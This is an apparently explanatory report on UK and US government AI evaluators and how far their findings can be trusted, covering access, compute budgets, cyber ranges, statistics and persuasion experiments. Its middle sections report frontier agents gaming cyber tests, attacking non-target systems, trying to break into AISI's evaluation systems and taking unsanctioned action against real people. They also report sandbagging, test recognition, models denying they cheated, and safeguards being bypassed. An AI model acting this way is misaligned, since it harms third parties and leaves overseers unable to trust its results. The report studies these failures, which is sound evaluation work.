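# Government AI safety evaluators and how far outsiders can rely on their published findings

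## What government AI evaluators are and who relies on them

A government AI evaluator is a state body that tests AI models and reports on what they can do and how they behave. It usually has no power to regulate the companies that build them. The two most prominent are the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom and a centre within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both study frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and test some of them before their developers put them on sale. AISI says Britain set it up because responsible action on AI requires technical expertise "in the heart of government".

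Evaluators test a model by giving it tasks. They may ask it hundreds of questions and score the answers, but many tests now involve agents, which are models that can take actions over many steps, such as running code or browsing the internet. A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, and a transcript is the record of what the agent wrote and did, sometimes with its stated reasoning. To measure hacking ability, evaluators use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent tries to carry out a complete attack. The AI Security Institute tested seven language models on two such ranges in a study from early 2026.

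An agent's final score and its transcript can support different conclusions. An agent may book the right flight but do something harmful along the way. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that nobody will notice the mistake without looking at every step the agent took. A finding is a factual conclusion about a model or an event that an evaluator states after reading the evidence. A regulator, court, business or citizen who acts on a finding is a relying party.

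Regulators sometimes run tests too, but they can also act on the results. Garance Burke, writing for the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), contrasted AI evaluation with car safety, where the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. AISI and CAISI test and report, but neither can prescribe standards. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give AISI binding regulatory functions. The reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), described AISI as committed to "rigorous, scientific research into the most serious emerging risks from AI".

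A developer's own safety team sees far more than any outsider can, and it can press for changes while the company is still building the model. But it works for a company that has a financial interest in the results and decides what to publish. Private evaluators are outside firms that test models with the developer's consent. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted them, but the Associated Press pointed out that developers can limit these firms' access and dispense with their evaluations. A government evaluator has public funding, so it doesn't depend on developers' fees, and it can draw on the state's security agencies. However, developers can refuse access to AISI and CAISI, as they can to private evaluators but not to a car regulator.

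### The British and American bodies

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce and launched as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, described it as the first state-backed organisation of its kind, with a mission to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its research has stayed broader than that list, and still covers whether AI systems behave as their makers intend and how they might influence people's views.

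In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department that housed AISI. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, as set out in that office's *Machinery of Government changes*.

The American body has changed its name twice. It began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute, which agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly with its British counterpart. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then in 2026 CAISSI, after "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. Documents under all three names come from essentially the same organisation, but its purpose has shifted. In its announcement of CAISI, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the Commerce Department complained that "censorship and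 regulations" had been passed off as national security, and promised that the centre would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation.

The current mandate on NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* combines duties that fit together a little awkwardly. CAISSI is to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and to make voluntary agreements with developers. It is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also to assess foreign models for back doors and malign influence, and to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

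| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Present name | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| Earlier names | Frontier AI Taskforce; AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute; Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Founded | 2023 | Under the Biden administration; active by April 2024 |
| Home | Cabinet Office | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
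| Legal basis | No direct regulatory powers | No statute sets out its duties |
| Budget | £66m a year; a further £120m announced in October 2026 | $10m a year from Congress, plus a $10m loan over two years |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Under a third of AISI's number |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The British budget and staff figures come from the AI Security Institute's description of itself before it moved to the Cabinet Office, and the extra £120m from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The best account of the American side is *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) put AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer put it at almost six times. The figures differ because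 Transformer included the loan and the Associated Press counted only the $10m from Congress. On either count, CAISI has far less to spend on testing, even though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are all based in the United States.

Both bodies are close to political power. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over CAISI. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others think the connection might bring the centre more attention and money. AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung,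 is the prime minister's AI adviser. Outsiders can take these British ties into account because they are formal and public, but the reported request to CAISI is known only from the anonymous accounts.

Other governments have similar bodies. Australia and Canada each have an AI Safety Institute, and AISI has partnerships with both. The Australian memorandum of May 2026, announced in DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, covers information sharing on frontier models and allows for staff exchanges. Japan, South Korea and Singapore also have institutes, and the European Union has an AI Office, which, unlike AISI and CAISI, has legal powers over developers. AISI also works with its counterparts through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common evaluation practices.

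### How voluntary access works

Access begins with an agreement between the evaluator and the developer. By 2026 AISI had announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a collaboration with Microsoft covering high-risk capabilities and the testing of safeguards. It had also described continuing voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. In the United States, CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. It also reported that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit directives from the Commerce Secretary, so the terms of access can change with the government as well as with the company. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed,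 without explanation, the part of its website describing the three agreements.

Under such an agreement, the developer gives the evaluator an early version of a model. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. A year later AISI examined what it called a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Early testing gives the developer time to fix problems the evaluator finds. But the tested model may differ somewhat from the one customers later use, because the developer can keep training it or change the filters around it. Anyone relying on a finding about a snapshot therefore needs some further reason to think it applies to the released product.

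Evaluators may also ask the developer to turn off some safeguards, such as a cyber classifier, which is a filter that blocks dangerous hacking requests. If an attack fails with the filter on, the score alone does not show whether the model lacked the skill or the filter blocked the attack. Evaluators therefore need the filter off to measure what the model itself can do. To test whether an ordinary customer could misuse the model, they need to leave the filter on and try to get around it.

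The two kinds of result are easy to confuse in a headline. A test in which a model completes an attack with its filters off shows an ability that matters if someone steals the model, breaks the safeguards or receives special access, but it doesn't show that anyone with a subscription can do the same.

Even with the filters off, an evaluator can underestimate a model by giving it too little time or poor tools. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through tools, prompts and computing budget. In 2026 AISI reported that raising the usual caps on computing changed the capability it measured, the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve and the apparent speed of progress. A few days of access with a small computing allowance can therefore produce different results from a month with a large one, though a press release may describe both as pre-deployment testing.

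Voluntary access has not always worked. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the new British institute had been unable to get some developers' models to test before release. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access in breach of the agreement at the Bletchley summit. The agreements and joint tests since then suggest that access has improved, but a list of successful tests leaves out any requests that developers declined.

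According to a 2026 House of Lords exchange in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before launch, including weaknesses that could expose instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted a law that would let AISI delay or prevent a launch. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models in advance, so the dispute was over what should follow from the results, not over access. Whether the release was reckless depends on how far Anthropic had fixed the weaknesses by then, which a list of problems found before launch does not show.

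Supporters of the voluntary system can point to the benefits of co-operation. AISI describes "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches and a role in supporting their safety decisions. A developer facing a legal demand has reason to hand over only what the law requires, and its lawyers may well want to vet each exchange. That is a real drawback of compulsion, but a voluntary institute must stay on good terms with the companies it reports on. A developer unhappy with a harsh finding could give slower or more limited access to its next model. Even if this has never happened, the possibility matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the findings.

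### What the developer still controls

An evaluator can design its own tests, hire its own staff and write its own conclusions, and still depend on the developer for much of the material it works with.

Evaluators depend on developers most obviously for access to the model itself. Most leading American models are closed, meaning they run on the developer's computers and outsiders send requests to them. The developer chooses which version outsiders can use and when access begins and ends. Open-weight models are an exception, because the developer publishes the trained model and anyone can run a copy. An evaluator needs no permission to test one, and another laboratory can repeat the test on the same files. In 2026, CAISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, after their developers released them.

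With a closed model, the evaluator also relies on the developer for the configuration, meaning the settings, filters and hidden instructions around the model. If the developer reports that it has switched off a classifier, the evaluator can check by sending requests that the classifier should block. It is harder to rule out a second filter that rarely acts, or a setting that limits how long the model reasons before it answers. The configuration could also be wrong by mistake, for example if an engineer connects the evaluator to the wrong version, and the published result might show no sign of it.

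Last, there is the record of the model's reasoning. An evaluator that runs an agent in its own test environment can log every command the agent issues there. But the text in which a closed model works through a problem before acting is produced on the developer's machines, and the developer can share it in full, send a summary or withhold it. That text is often the best available evidence about simulation awareness, which is a model's belief, right or wrong, that its situation is a test and not real. An agent that attacks a company's server because it thinks the company is fictional poses a different problem from one that knows the company exists. If the evaluator has only the developer's summary, its finding about what the agent believed depends partly on the developer's judgement. Even a complete record has limits, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its behaviour.

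### Who relies on the findings

Ministers are the most direct users. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" in AI, and based the warning on a letter from AISI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quoted the institute's view that capabilities could outrun the ability to control them, though the institute said it remained "highly uncertain". This is a forecast by experts and should be read as one, but the same letter or speech can also contain findings that someone with the same access could check, such as a statement that a given model completed a given attack in a given number of runs.

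Regulators and other public bodies need evaluators' findings because few of them can test a frontier model themselves. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's authority on cyber defence. NIST has announced that CAISI will support evaluation in federal procurement through an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. Findings may still have little influence on decisions, however. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in 2026, CAISI had apparently tested the model only days before. According to Transformer, those evaluations seem to have had little influence on the outcome, which emerged from a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders.

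Parliaments use evaluators as expert witnesses, with mixed success. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained in a letter that a request to meet AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, although the meeting was central to its inquiry into AI and the workforce. After an AI incident, a Commons committee on science and technology asked ministers in a letter whether developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

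In court, a judge must first decide whether evidence is admissible, meaning that the court may consider it at all, and the judge or jury then decides how much weight to give it. An evaluator's published finding may reach a court long after the test, without the transcripts or the people who ran the test. Citizens and small businesses usually learn of a finding from a news story, the evaluator's website or a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and how it was tested. The system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but the developers chose the wording and context.

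### Four questions to ask of a finding

People who rely on a finding but cannot repeat the test can still ask how the finding was produced. The same four questions apply to a capability score, a comparison of two models, an incident report or a simulation.

A description of the evaluator's access should include the model version, the safeguards that were active, the length of the testing period and whether the evaluator saw the model's full reasoning. Brief access to an early snapshot supports a narrower claim than continued access to the released product.

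The number of runs in an evaluation matters because an agent may succeed once and fail nine times at the same task. It also matters how hard the evaluator tried to elicit the ability, since a success shows that the model can do the task under the test conditions, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator stopped too soon. For an agent, it also helps to know whether anyone read the transcripts or a program only checked the final answer.

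Developers have the most obvious interest in an evaluation's result, but governments have interests too. In a presentation of March 2026, NIST (2026) listed support for the adoption of AI throughout the US economy, and of American AI abroad, among CAISI's areas of focus. This does not prove that a comparison of American and Chinese models is biased, but it is a reason to look closely at how CAISI chose the tests. In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic are to give up to £200m in model credits to a new state biosecurity laboratory. The credits do not go to AISI, but they make two of the companies it tests donors to the government it serves. The technology industry's trade association, techUK, also supports the institute. Its *Budget Bytes* welcomed the extra £120m, which techUK had lobbied for. Companies may want credible testing, or they may simply rather have an evaluator without powers than a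 regulator with them.

An evaluator can also have a stake in what it reports about itself. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI designed and ran the test, then wrote the account of what went wrong. Its staff knew the system better than anyone else, so their account is worth having, but they also had a reputation to protect. A review by an independent body, one that neither caused the event nor ran the test, would avoid this conflict of interest.

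Government evaluators do not publish all of their work. Some omissions have a sound purpose, since a detailed account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. Others are harder to assess. AISI's website offers "many" of its tools and findings, which implies that others stay private, and the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. If an evaluator has published nothing about a model, an outsider cannot tell whether it never tested the model, tested it and found nothing alarming, or found something and withheld it.

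## Tests of what a model can do

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone gives it a goal and the means to pursue it. AISI separately studies what models do unasked, through simulations such as those it ran with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AISI's cyber tests are a useful example of a capability evaluation because the institute has published how many runs it made, how much computing it allowed and some of what went wrong.

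### Setting up a cyber test

The evaluator first chooses a task whose outcome a program can check. AISI often uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent must find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. To reach it, the agent may have to work out what a compiled program does without its source code, or exploit a flaw in a website. A program then compares the submitted string with the right one, which the agent has almost no chance of guessing.

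The AI Security Institute (AISI) grades these tasks by the experience a person would need. On its December 2025 scale, an apprentice-level task calls for less than a year of experience and an expert-level task typically for ten years or more. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at that level. AISI keeps many of its tasks private so they are less likely to turn up in a model's training data, but this means outsiders can't inspect them or judge how hard they are.

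A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. The scaffold also has to work around the model's limited working memory. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one method. When the record of a run passes 130,000 tokens (fragments of text, usually a little shorter than an English word), the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier part. A poor summary might omit a password the model found hours earlier, so the quality of the scaffold affects the score.

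The evaluator must also decide what the agent can access and which safeguards stay on. In the exercise that led to its July 2026 incident, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents access to the open internet, because a capable human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It acknowledged that the public doesn't get frontier models in this form. AISI's post on Mythos Preview gave run counts and token budgets but did not state whether any classifiers were on. A reader would need to know this before applying the result to a product.

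### How much computing to allow

Every run has a limit, usually a token budget, at which the evaluator stops the agent. Until late 2025 the limit rarely mattered much, because models tended to get stuck before they reached it. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, then tested older and newer models with much larger budgets. They reported in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

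The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget. Each further gain of that size therefore takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before. Single runs are still fairly cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, the average run cost AISI about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Testing becomes expensive because evaluators run many tasks several times each.

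AISI's *More compute, more capability* later looked beyond hacking. It reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a test of answers about health, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds.

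If performance is still rising when the evaluator stops the test, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. A fixed token budget also cuts off the longest tasks first, because tasks that take people longer tend to take agents more tokens. No model finished AISI's 32-step network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that no model could complete it.

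The token budget even changes how fast AI appears to be improving. AISI tracks progress with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimated that before its newest results the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Raising the cap to 50 million made the trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper and increased the estimated horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14.

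AISI set the low cap to keep models comparable over time, and because without it the newest models solve so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But the longest task in the suite AISI described in May takes a human 12 hours, so a horizon of 14 hours depends on extrapolation. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and for many of the tasks AISI used experts' estimates of how long they take instead of timing anyone.

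### The 32-step network attack

Capture-the-flag tasks mostly test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion links dozens of steps across several machines. AISI built its cyber ranges to test these longer attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network in which the agent starts with a foothold and must complete 32 steps, from surveying the machines to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

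In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview had finished in 3 of 10 runs, each limited to 100 million tokens. No model had finished before. Its ten runs averaged 22 steps, so the seven unfinished ones must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

In May AISI reported on a later saved version, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview. It finished in 6 of 10 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. This checkpoint was also the first to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment.

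| Model | Range | Runs finished | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, April checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

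### What ten runs can establish

AISI published the counts in the table, and the intervals are calculated from them using the standard Clopper-Pearson method. If a model has a fixed chance p of finishing any one run, and the runs are independent, the probability of exactly k successes in ten runs is C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs succeed.

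For a result of 3 in 10, the lower end of the interval is the success rate p at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, about 7%. The upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time, about 65%. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with AISI's result. The same calculation for 6 in 10 gives 26% to 88%.

The two intervals overlap from 26% to 65%, but overlap alone doesn't prove that the checkpoints are equally good. By Fisher's exact test, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time if both checkpoints had the same success rate. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing true success rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 40 runs of each checkpoint.

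The newer checkpoint may well be better. It completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had not, and AISI also measured how many steps each run completed, which is more informative than counting finished runs. But the evidence falls well short of showing that the model's hacking ability doubled in a month. Likewise, the identical results for GPT-5.5 and the April checkpoint do not show that the two are equally capable.

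Counting only finished runs can also exaggerate a small change in reliability. If an agent had to pass 32 independent steps with one attempt at each, it would need about 96% reliability per step to finish 30% of its runs, and about 98% to finish 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty and agents can retry them, so this is only a rough illustration.

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains Pass@k, a common statistic for the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k runs. A task with a 30% chance of success per run counts as solved 30% of the time under Pass@1 but 83% of the time under Pass@5. The model is equally capable in both cases but gets more attempts under Pass@5, so pass rates with different values of k aren't comparable.

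All these intervals describe repeated runs on the same simulated network, so they can't account for how the model would do on a different one, and AISI had only two ranges. The Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, which built an open set of ranges for *AgentCyberRange* (2026), also found that results varied a great deal from run to run. AISI has since released optstop, a tool that it says continues a test where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is precise enough.

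### Why a failure proves less than a success

A genuine success shows that the model can do the task, but a run can fail for many reasons besides lack of ability.

Chance can make a test understate what a model can do. A model that succeeds in one run out of ten on average would fail all ten of its test runs about 35% of the time. The evaluator would then report no successes, although an attacker who could make 22 attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, repeated failures might alert the defenders, so each attempt carries more risk than it does in a cyber range.

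An agent may also fail because it ran out of tokens, its scaffold worked poorly, or the test itself was faulty. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task so that no agent could solve it, and a score of zero on that task would have revealed nothing about an agent's ability. An obstacle in one part of a test can also hide an ability that another part is meant to measure. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range, but AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections, so the failure was not good evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

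A model might also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The cues that reveal a test may be hard to remove. When AISI deployed an open-source agent inside one of its sandboxes, the agent identified the institute by name despite countermeasures. AISI has tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging, but an evaluator who finds no sign of it still can't be sure that the model performed as well as it could.

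An evaluator can better support a claim that a model can't do a task by raising the budget until performance levels off, trying several scaffolds, running the task many more times and checking that the task is solvable. If the model still fails, the evaluator has shown that a serious effort didn't bring out the ability, which is weaker than proof but still useful to people relying on the finding.

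### Cheating and the reading of transcripts

An apparent success can also mislead if the agent found the flag by a route the task did not allow. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defined cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that reaches the goal by an unintended shortcut. Agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target and probed the evaluation software to see if it would leak the answer. AISI did not use the word to imply that the models meant to deceive anyone, although CyberScoop called their behaviour deception.

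AISI used another language model to read each run's reasoning and actions and flag attempts to cheat. It refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples people had found by hand. The monitor may still have missed some attempts, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. All five models in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less, which AISI took as a sign that cheating depends on the details of training as well as raw ability.

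The sample was much larger than for the ranges. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) puts it at 475 runs per model. That is consistent with the 14.1% that The Decoder reported, which would be 67 cheating runs in 475. With that many runs, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, if the runs are independent. The results cover a narrower set of tests than some coverage suggested. AISI's opening line refers to cheating in "all of our capability evaluations", but the data come from cyber tests, and AISI's index of posts adds the word "cyber".

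The worst case occurred in the misconfigured task that no agent could solve. The model tried to break into AISI's evaluation systems by writing and running code on an outside service on the open internet, and set off a security alert. AISI reported no damage or leak, but said the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

Asking the models afterwards about cheating did not work well as a check. They did not consistently admit to attempts, and they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

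For this reason AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand for all of its published capability evaluations. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated without being caught in the results it reports. This assurance has some value because a false success would otherwise look the same as a real one, but it only covers cheating that the reviewers could recognise. AISI also expects its methods to become less effective as models improve. Reading transcripts slows down publication and may not make a compromised test usable. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a research non-profit. In the United States, CAISI has also found models cheating and has built a tool to search its old transcripts for it.

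Transcripts matter for honest runs as well, since they may reveal that a software fault caused what looks like a lack of skill. The British and American institutes' joint 2024 report on OpenAI's o1 has separate sections on agent design, the number and cost of attempts, uncertainty and transcript review (US AISI, 2024). This information lets readers judge a score, but news stories that quote a single percentage usually omit it.

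### Experiments with people

A program can check whether an agent found a flag in a cyber test, but researchers have to measure changes in people's opinions to tell whether a model is persuasive. AISI has done this in large experiments with university partners, using far larger samples than in its cyber range tests.

The first study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model instructed to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

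The design of the test affected the result here too. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by an average of 8.3 percentage points, while models told to offer facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive reply from at least 12 candidates. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding the effect of a much larger commercial model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

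Making the models more persuasive made them somewhat less accurate. Fact-checkers and an automated system judged 81% of the models' claims accurate overall, but the share for a later version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use information. A month after the initial measurement, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained.

The second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers offered most groups of human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000 and gave several of them time to prepare. The table shows how much further AI moved opinion than each group did.

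| Human persuaders | Selection or preparation | AI's lead, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 8.2 (6.7–9.7) |
| 87 selected members of the public | Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 (4.1–7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues and had about 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 (3.1–6.1) |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Practised against the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 (2.5–5.7) |
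| 19 professional canvassers | Had a week's notice of the issues | 5.9 (4.3–7.5) |

When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it lost its advantage and did about as well as the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The finding therefore applies to AI writing long, fast replies, and might not hold in a medium that limits the length of replies.

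The last experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by about 21p per person and the canvassers by about 7p. Giving away a bonus is easier than giving away savings, so the result doesn't show that AI would triple a charity's income.

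The effects also faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered about their political opinions, most of them ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

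*Science* published the first study in December 2025, after peer review. Peer reviewers can question the methods, ask for further analysis and recommend rejection, but they seldom repeat an experiment. Hackenburg and his colleagues had also registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards, and they released their code and replication materials so that others could check the calculations. The second study is a preprint, a paper released before journal review, but its experiments were also registered in advance.

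AISI's range results are harder to check. To repeat them, an outsider would need the range, the same checkpoint and the developer's co-operation. But AISI reported on Mythos Preview in the month Anthropic announced it, while the persuasion study appeared in *Science* almost seven months after its last experiment ended. By then companies had released newer models than those the study tested. Someone relying on these findings may have to choose between a quick result that few people have checked and a better-checked one about an older model.

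### From the tested model to the product on sale

The persuasion findings apply fairly directly to commercial models. In the first study, the researchers used the closed models as their developers supplied them, and in many conditions they mainly added an instruction to persuade, which a political campaign could also write. A campaign would have more trouble finding people willing to discuss politics with a chatbot for several minutes without pay, as both research teams acknowledged.

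Readers of a cyber result first need to know whether the classifiers were on during the test. If they were off, a success doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. But readers can't assume the classifiers would stop every customer, because in February 2026 AISI described an automated technique for defeating the safeguards of even the best-defended systems.

A well-supported failure is easier to apply to the product. If a model can't complete an attack with its filters off, a generous budget and good tools, it won't be able to with filters on. This only holds for the same version of the model, and the two sets of results for Mythos Preview show that versions under one name may perform differently. It also becomes less reliable as scaffolds improve and computing gets cheaper, because customers may later have better tools and more computing power than the evaluator did.

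Results also depend on the target, and AISI's ranges had no defenders, no active security software and no penalty for setting off alarms. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a 2026 paper on AI export controls, cites the National Cyber Security Centre as saying in March 2026 that attacks by then-current models were noisy and fairly easy to detect. That was before AISI published its results for Mythos Preview, so it may not hold for newer models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch did not cause a catastrophe. This is some evidence that a high score need not lead quickly to widespread harm, but it doesn't show how far safeguards, defenders or attackers' slowness to adopt the tools each limited the harm.

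If a model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, a hospital manager could reasonably conclude that an attacker with the same access to the model might take over a small, poorly defended network after getting inside. The result does not mean that the hospital faces a 60% chance of a successful attack, because the test did not measure how many attackers have such access, how they would get in or how the hospital's defences would respond. After the Mythos Preview tests, AISI advised applying security updates regularly, controlling who has access to systems and keeping thorough logs, all of which also help against human attackers.

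## Comparisons of rival models and joint testing between governments

Some of the most widely quoted findings from government evaluators rank one country's models against another's. A company choosing a model may want to know whether an American or a Chinese one is safer, and a government may want to know how soon a model that anyone can download will have a dangerous ability. To answer either question, the evaluator must test several models under comparable conditions. It must also choose which tasks and models to include and how to measure cost, and different reasonable choices can produce quite different rankings.

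### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

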